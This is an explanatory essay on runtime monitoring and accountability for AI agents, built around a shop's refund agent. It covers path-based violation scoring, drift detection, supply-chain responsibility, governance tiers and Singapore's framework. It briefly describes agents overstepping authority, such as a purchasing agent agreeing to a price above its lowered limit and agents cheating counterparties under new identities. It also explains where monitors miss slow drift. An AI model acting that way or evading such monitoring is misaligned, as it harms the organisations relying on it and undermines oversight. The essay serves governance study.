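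Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take account of an agent's path, meaning the steps it has already taken. Each rule also considers which agent is acting, the step it proposes next, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The rule returns a score from 0 to 1, intended as the probability that the next step would be a violation. The system then allows the step, pauses it (for example, to ask a person), or blocks it.

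An ordinary permission is a simple case of such a rule that ignores the path. For example, it allows or forbids an agent to send email regardless of what the agent has read. A path-based rule can score an email to an outsider as 0 if the agent has seen nothing sensitive, and as 0.75 if it has opened a record at level 3 on a four-level sensitivity scale.

The shop could require staff approval whenever the refund agent's payments to one account would exceed 400 dollars in 30 days. Three claims of 180 dollars are each below the 200-dollar limit, but the third would bring the total to 540 dollars and go to a member of staff. The software only has to store a running total for each account. If the shop used one agent for email and another for chat, both would need to use the same total. A weekly cap on all refunds would limit the damage from mistakes spread over many customers.

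Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of several rules with the formula

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is one rule's score. Ten rules that each return a mild 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which could block a harmless step. They acknowledge this problem and advise organisations to run new rules in a mode that only flags steps before letting them block anything. The formula also gives the true probability of a violation only if the rules' violations are independent. Two rules that react to the same suspicious email with 0.5 each produce 0.75, although the second may have added no information.

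Path-based rules can still miss slow drift, because every path may look acceptable while the overall pattern changes. Marín and Chaudhary compare recent behaviour with a reference period, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each outcome, it multiplies the recent share p by ln(p/q), where q is the earlier share, and adds up the results. Suppose the refund agent used to pay 70% of claims, refuse 20% and pass 10% to staff, and the shares are now 80%, 15% and 5%. The divergence is about 0.03, compared with 0 for no change. The shop can conclude that the mix of outcomes has shifted, but it would need another blind sample to find out whether customers are making better claims or the agent has become too generous.

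Neither proposal includes measured results. Kaptein and colleagues, who are linked to a company that builds such a system, expect the checks to take little time compared with running the language model, but haven't measured this. Their scores are also not yet calibrated, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of steps with that score are violations. Marín and Chaudhary leave quantitative testing to later work.

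### What monitoring by vectors costs

Path-based rules require a log of what an agent read, wrote and paid, so the log contains the customer data that the shop wants to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the decisions widely available to auditors and restricting access to the content. Override rates also measure employees, who may reasonably want to know whether their manager will judge them by these figures.

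False alarms are probably the largest ongoing burden of monitoring. Suppose the shop pays 5,200 refunds a year, 10 of them fraudulent, and a rule catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 2% of the honest ones. Staff would get about 104 false alarms and 9 real ones. With more than eleven false alarms for every real one, they may start to dismiss alarms unread and miss the fraud that the monitoring was supposed to detect.

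Setting an alarm threshold means deciding whether false alarms or missed violations are worse. Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer some false alarms to missed violations. Yet the part of their system that learns the thresholds loses 2 points for a false positive and only 1 for a false negative, which, on the usual meaning of those terms, would push it towards missing more violations. The system can also tighten its own restrictions but not loosen them, so a person has to undo any that are too strict. Marín and Chaudhary warn that customer groups with little data can end up with stricter thresholds and more blocked requests, which the system then treats as further evidence against those groups.

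Staff can also learn to game an indicator. If the manager decides that a healthy override rate is at least 5%, employees can reach it by rewording one draft in twenty without checking any amounts. The rate is therefore more useful to the shop as a prompt to investigate than as a target. The blind sample is harder to game, because staff can do well in it only if the refunds they approve are correct.

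## Assigning responsibility for harm

Suppose a fraudster writes to the shop in the name of a customer who has returned a kettle, says her old account is closed and asks for the refund in a new one. The agent pays 180 dollars into the fraudster's account, without approval because the amount is below the limit. Asking who is responsible then raises three separate questions:

- Who had to act beforehand to prevent such a payment?
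- Who must explain afterwards how it happened?
- Who pays for the loss?

Each question can have a different answer. Suppose the shop bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's model and connected it to a payment tool from a fourth company. The shop probably still owes the customer her refund, so it bears the loss first. But the supplier of the payment tool could have prevented the fraud by refusing to pay unfamiliar accounts, and the vendor may be the only party that can explain why the agent acted on the email.

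### Duties that follow roles

Category-based law mainly answers the first question. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's tier determines the duties, which are divided among the parties according to their roles. *Regulating AI Agents* distinguishes three roles: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. In the example, these are the model's developer, the vendor and the shop. A company can usually work out its role before anything goes wrong, and a regulator knows whom to ask for the technical documentation without first reconstructing the failure.

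However, if the shop had the agent judge customers' creditworthiness, the shop would legally become the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor would then have to supply documentation, describe known limitations and give technical access for testing. The Digital Omnibus spelled out this obligation in 2026, but it does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system to a high-risk use. The shop could then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

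The Act partly addresses the second question. Authorities can inspect and investigate companies, and Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer for an explanation. The Act does little about the third question. Authorities can fine a company or have a system withdrawn, but the Act gives injured people no right to sue, so they have to rely on other EU laws.

*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that enforcement falls almost entirely on the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, while the experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 200 people to implement the EU AI Act. An understaffed regulator is unlikely to investigate a lost refund for a kettle, and the AI agent handling the refund isn't high-risk under the Act in any case.

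### The many-hands problem

Several parties shape what an AI agent does, and often none of them has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this the "many-hands problem" and argues that the Act recognises it in principle but doesn't solve it.

The Act assumes that companies further down the supply chain can manage risks with information from those above them. But a model's developer can't foresee every risk that arises once a vendor adds tools and a shop sets the agent's permissions. The vendor and the shop know these details but may lack timely information about the model or the technical means to monitor and stop the agent.

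The gap is widest for companies that supply tools. The maker of the payment tool is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so under the Act its cooperation depends mainly on its contracts with providers of high-risk systems. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, but a small vendor may not be able to get a large payment company to accept them.

*Regulating AI Agents* traces much of the difficulty to rules aimed at technical artefacts. The Act treats a model or system as a distinct object whose risks can be identified and attributed to particular parties. An agent's risks also depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which is why the refund agent could become riskier without changing tier.

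Laws in California and New York place the heavier duties on large developers instead of tying them to a particular model or system. But a small company can also build or deploy a dangerous agent. *Regulating AI Agents* recommends paying more attention to the environments where agents work, and to the contract, tort and financial law that already governs them. It leaves the details to future work.

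This criticism is strongest for tool suppliers, whom the Act's roles leave out. It is weaker for deployers, because that role belongs to whoever uses a system and is partly meant to cover the setting in which it is used. Changing what the rules target would also still leave four companies controlling different parts of the refund agent.

### Assigning each vector to whoever controls it

The case for vectors is that someone controls most of them, so each can have its own responsible party.

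| Vector | Who controls it | What could have prevented the fraud | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour: how easily a false email misleads it | Model developer | Training and testing on fraudulent emails | Test results for that version |
| Accounts the payment tool accepts | Tool supplier | Refusing accounts the customer has never used | Record of the request and the account |
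| Tool permissions: whether the agent may change account details | Vendor | Leaving this function off by default | The settings it delivered |
| Approval settings: how much the agent may pay alone | The shop | A lower limit | Who changed the limit, and when |

This division is finer than the Act's three roles and includes the tool supplier. It also avoids blaming a party for something it couldn't change.

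Any of the four measures could have stopped the payment, so asking whether a different value would have prevented the harm doesn't distinguish between the rows. The table identifies everyone who could have acted, but establishing fault also requires deciding who should have acted.

To settle who is responsible, the parties need an agreed standard for each vector. For example, the tool supplier might promise that the tool will hold any payment to an account added in the last 30 days until an employee confirms it. If the tool pays into an account added that morning without confirmation, the supplier has broken its promise. Without such a standard, each company can blame the other three. The standard also has to be in a law or contract, because a profile creates no duties by itself.

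Before any harm occurs, the accountability dimension that Engin and Hand propose can show that the second and third questions will be hard to answer. They illustrate this with a hypothetical AI system that dispatches emergency services. At first, people make most of the decisions and accountability is clear. As the system expands and acts more independently, responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. A city that tracked this change could decide in advance who answers for a late ambulance.

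### When two reasonable choices are dangerous together

Responsibility is harder to assign when the danger comes from a combination of changes. Suppose the agent originally returned money only to the card the customer had used, and staff approved every refund. The vendor then lets the agent accept new account details by email, because cards expire. In the same week, the shop stops requiring approval for refunds of up to 200 dollars.

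| | Refunds go only to the original card | The agent accepts new account details |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff approve every refund** | Two safeguards | An employee can question the new account |
| **The agent pays small refunds alone** | The money still reaches the real customer | A fraudster can redirect the refund |

The vendor's change was reasonable as long as staff checked each payment, and the shop's was reasonable as long as money could go only to the original card. Each can truthfully say that its change would have been harmless without the other's.

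In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem "diffuse causation", in which harm emerges from individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. They distinguish it from cases in which the records are incomplete, or complete but hard to interpret. Better record-keeping can help in those cases, but even a perfect log of the two changes wouldn't show that one of them was the real cause.

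The companies could still divide the loss by a formula. Whichever change came second raised the possible loss from nothing to 180 dollars, so averaging over the two orders gives each company 90 dollars. But an equal split doesn't account for who was better placed to notice the danger. The shop knew about both settings if the vendor announced its change; otherwise, neither company knew enough to see the problem.

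Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owner or approval authority, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor. The shop could name an owner for the whole refund process and require that person's consent before either setting changes. Its contract could require the vendor to announce changes before making them. Vectors would show which settings to compare, but the shop would still need an owner to make sure somebody compared them.

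### One organisation, several, or nobody in charge

The shop can name such an owner because it runs the refund process. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute examine how far this kind of control extends when agents from different organisations interact. They define three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two of the agents.

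**Singular governance** means that one organisation governs every agent. It can set all the permissions and keep all the logs, so it has little excuse if it can't find out what happened. It may still not know which agent caused the harm, or it may know the agent but not the person who authorised it, for example because the agent used a login shared by several people or agents. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a separate identity linked to a named owner, and say that mature standards for this already exist.

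**Federated governance** means that several organisations accept a common set of rules, for instance as members of a marketplace. Their agreement can specify who is liable and how they resolve disputes. The main new difficulty is evidence, since each organisation's logs cover only its own systems. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and a tamper-evident log in which each organisation signs its own records. An organisation can't later change a signed record without detection, but the signature doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

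In one example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars on servers. During the negotiation, the company realises that it meant 10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The company's system was at fault, but the marketplace could have reduced the damage with a cooling-off period. Responsibility for prevention can therefore extend to the body that writes the shared rules, even when one participant made the mistake.

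Open environments have no shared authority, and an agent may be unable to identify the parties it deals with. No one is required to give agents identities, so an agent can cheat one company and approach the next under another name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A victim may have no one to claim compensation from, even if they can prove which agent caused the loss.

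Reid and colleagues advise organisations in open environments to treat every counterparty as untrustworthy and to limit what their own agents can do. This puts most of the responsibility for prevention on the organisation that deploys the agents, because its agents' permissions are the only ones it can reliably control.

The refund agent doesn't belong in the first tier, even though the shop governs it, because it answers emails from anyone, and some of those emails may come from customers' own agents. Reid and colleagues warn against this misclassification and list customer-service agents that handle refund disputes among their examples of open environments. Their tiers are useful because they show who is able to act, but they don't settle who pays, which Reid and colleagues leave to lawyers and regulators.

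### Singapore's framework

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), combines vectors with named responsibilities. It offers guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and describes an agent partly by its *action-space* (what it may do) and its *autonomy* (how far it can decide when and how to act). One of its example arrangements, which the refund agent now uses, requires human approval only at critical steps, such as payments above a set amount.

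IMDA starts from the principle that humans remain accountable for what agents do. It recognises that responsibilities designed for static workflows don't fit agents, and that accountability becomes diffuse when many parties are involved. It therefore tells organisations to define who is responsible for what, internally and with outside vendors. It also tells them to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the approvers still exercise effective oversight.

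Users have responsibilities too, and an organisation should tell them what these are, what the agent can do and which data it can access. At the shop, staff who approve large refunds need to know that the agent accepts new account details by email, because it would be unfair to blame them for missing a danger that nobody had mentioned.

Singapore updated the framework on 20 May 2026. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the update expands the guidance on human accountability and on risks from multiple agents. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it also adds case studies on agents from third parties. A vendor contract matters most when the agent comes from a third party, because guidance alone doesn't give the shop a claim against its vendor.

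### Two kinds of legal certainty

A common objection to vectors is that companies need to know their legal position, which categories make clear. Engin and Hand reply that categories offer "certainty through fixedness", while their own approach offers "certainty through transparency of process". Under their approach, a company would know which dimensions the regulator measures, where the thresholds are now and how the regulator can change them, but it wouldn't know that its system was permanently low-risk.

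Whether this is enough for a company planning a product depends on the timetable. Suppose a firm needs 18 months to build an agent that pays invoices, and the law requires human approval for payments above 1,000 dollars. If the regulator reviews the limit on fixed dates and gives a year's notice of changes, the firm can make the limit an adjustable setting. If the regulator can change the limit at any time, knowing the process is much less useful. A change that affects the whole design, such as a ban on agents that remember past customers, would also cost the firm far more than a new spending limit.

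Categories are less fixed than the objection implies. The EU gave final approval to postponing its high-risk rules only on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the first of them were due to apply. Still, a small firm might reasonably prefer a category, because it would only have to answer one question about its product's purpose, without measuring anything or following threshold reviews.

The customer whose refund went to a fraudster has to know which rules applied on the day of the payment and what the agent was allowed to do then. When thresholds move, both may have changed by the time she complains, and the shop holds most of the evidence. She needs dated versions of the thresholds and the agent's profile, and a right to see the relevant parts, because a published process for future changes wouldn't show what applied to her payment.

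With that evidence, vectors could serve the claimant better than a category. She can argue carelessness much more easily from the fact that a refund agent sent 180 dollars to a new account without any check than from its "low-risk" classification. A category helps more when its rule prohibits or requires something specific. If a company skips a mandatory assessment, for example, she can point to the breach, although she may still have to show that it caused her loss.

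She gets no money back under either approach. The simplest solution would be a rule that the shop must refund her at once and then seek contributions from the vendor or the tool supplier. She wouldn't have to understand the supply chain, and the companies could dispute the table of vectors among themselves.

### What risk regulation leaves out

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law article, Kaminski argues that treating harms as risks is a choice with consequences. This deeper objection applies to both categories and vectors. A risk concerns the future and is usually assessed across a population, whereas a harm has happened to a particular person. If the shop wrongly refuses 5 of its 5,200 refunds a year, its error rate of about 0.1% may look excellent on a dashboard, even though five customers are still without their money.

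Kaminski points out that risk regulation often doesn't compensate people for harm. Lawsuits can, and being able to hold someone to account also respects people's dignity. Kaminski was writing about a draft of the AI Act that gave affected people no individual rights. The final version gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't compensate them for lost money.

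Risk regulation works best for harms that people can count, such as misdirected payments, and less well for harms that are hard to measure, such as a loss of dignity or privacy. This problem is a particular risk with vectors, because a regulator may choose the attributes that are easiest to measure and neglect the rest. Categories can name a protected interest without measuring it, but someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

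A number can also hide a political choice. Kaminski describes how US regulators used a factor of one hundred to convert the results of animal studies into safe limits for people. The factor looked scientific but partly reflected a judgement about how cautious to be. The shop's 200-dollar limit also involves a judgement, because data can show how much fraud to expect at each limit but not how much customers should have to tolerate.

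Kaminski also argues that risk regulation tends to assume that a technology will be used and then tries to fix it. The EU's categories partly avoid this because they include outright bans. A set of thresholds could include bans too, but a profile full of adjustable settings encourages a company to ask which setting to change, and the company may never ask whether to use an agent for the task at all.

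Finally, court cases can reveal problems that lead regulators to update their rules. Without court cases, regulators may rely on regular reviews, and Kaminski warns that such adaptive methods can give the regulated industry too much influence. This is a serious problem for Engin and Hand's movable thresholds, because companies would probably supply much of the evidence for moving them. Claims from injured people would provide evidence that companies don't control. Kaminski acknowledges, though, that US tort law would miss many harms from AI, especially when the cause is unclear or each person's loss is small.
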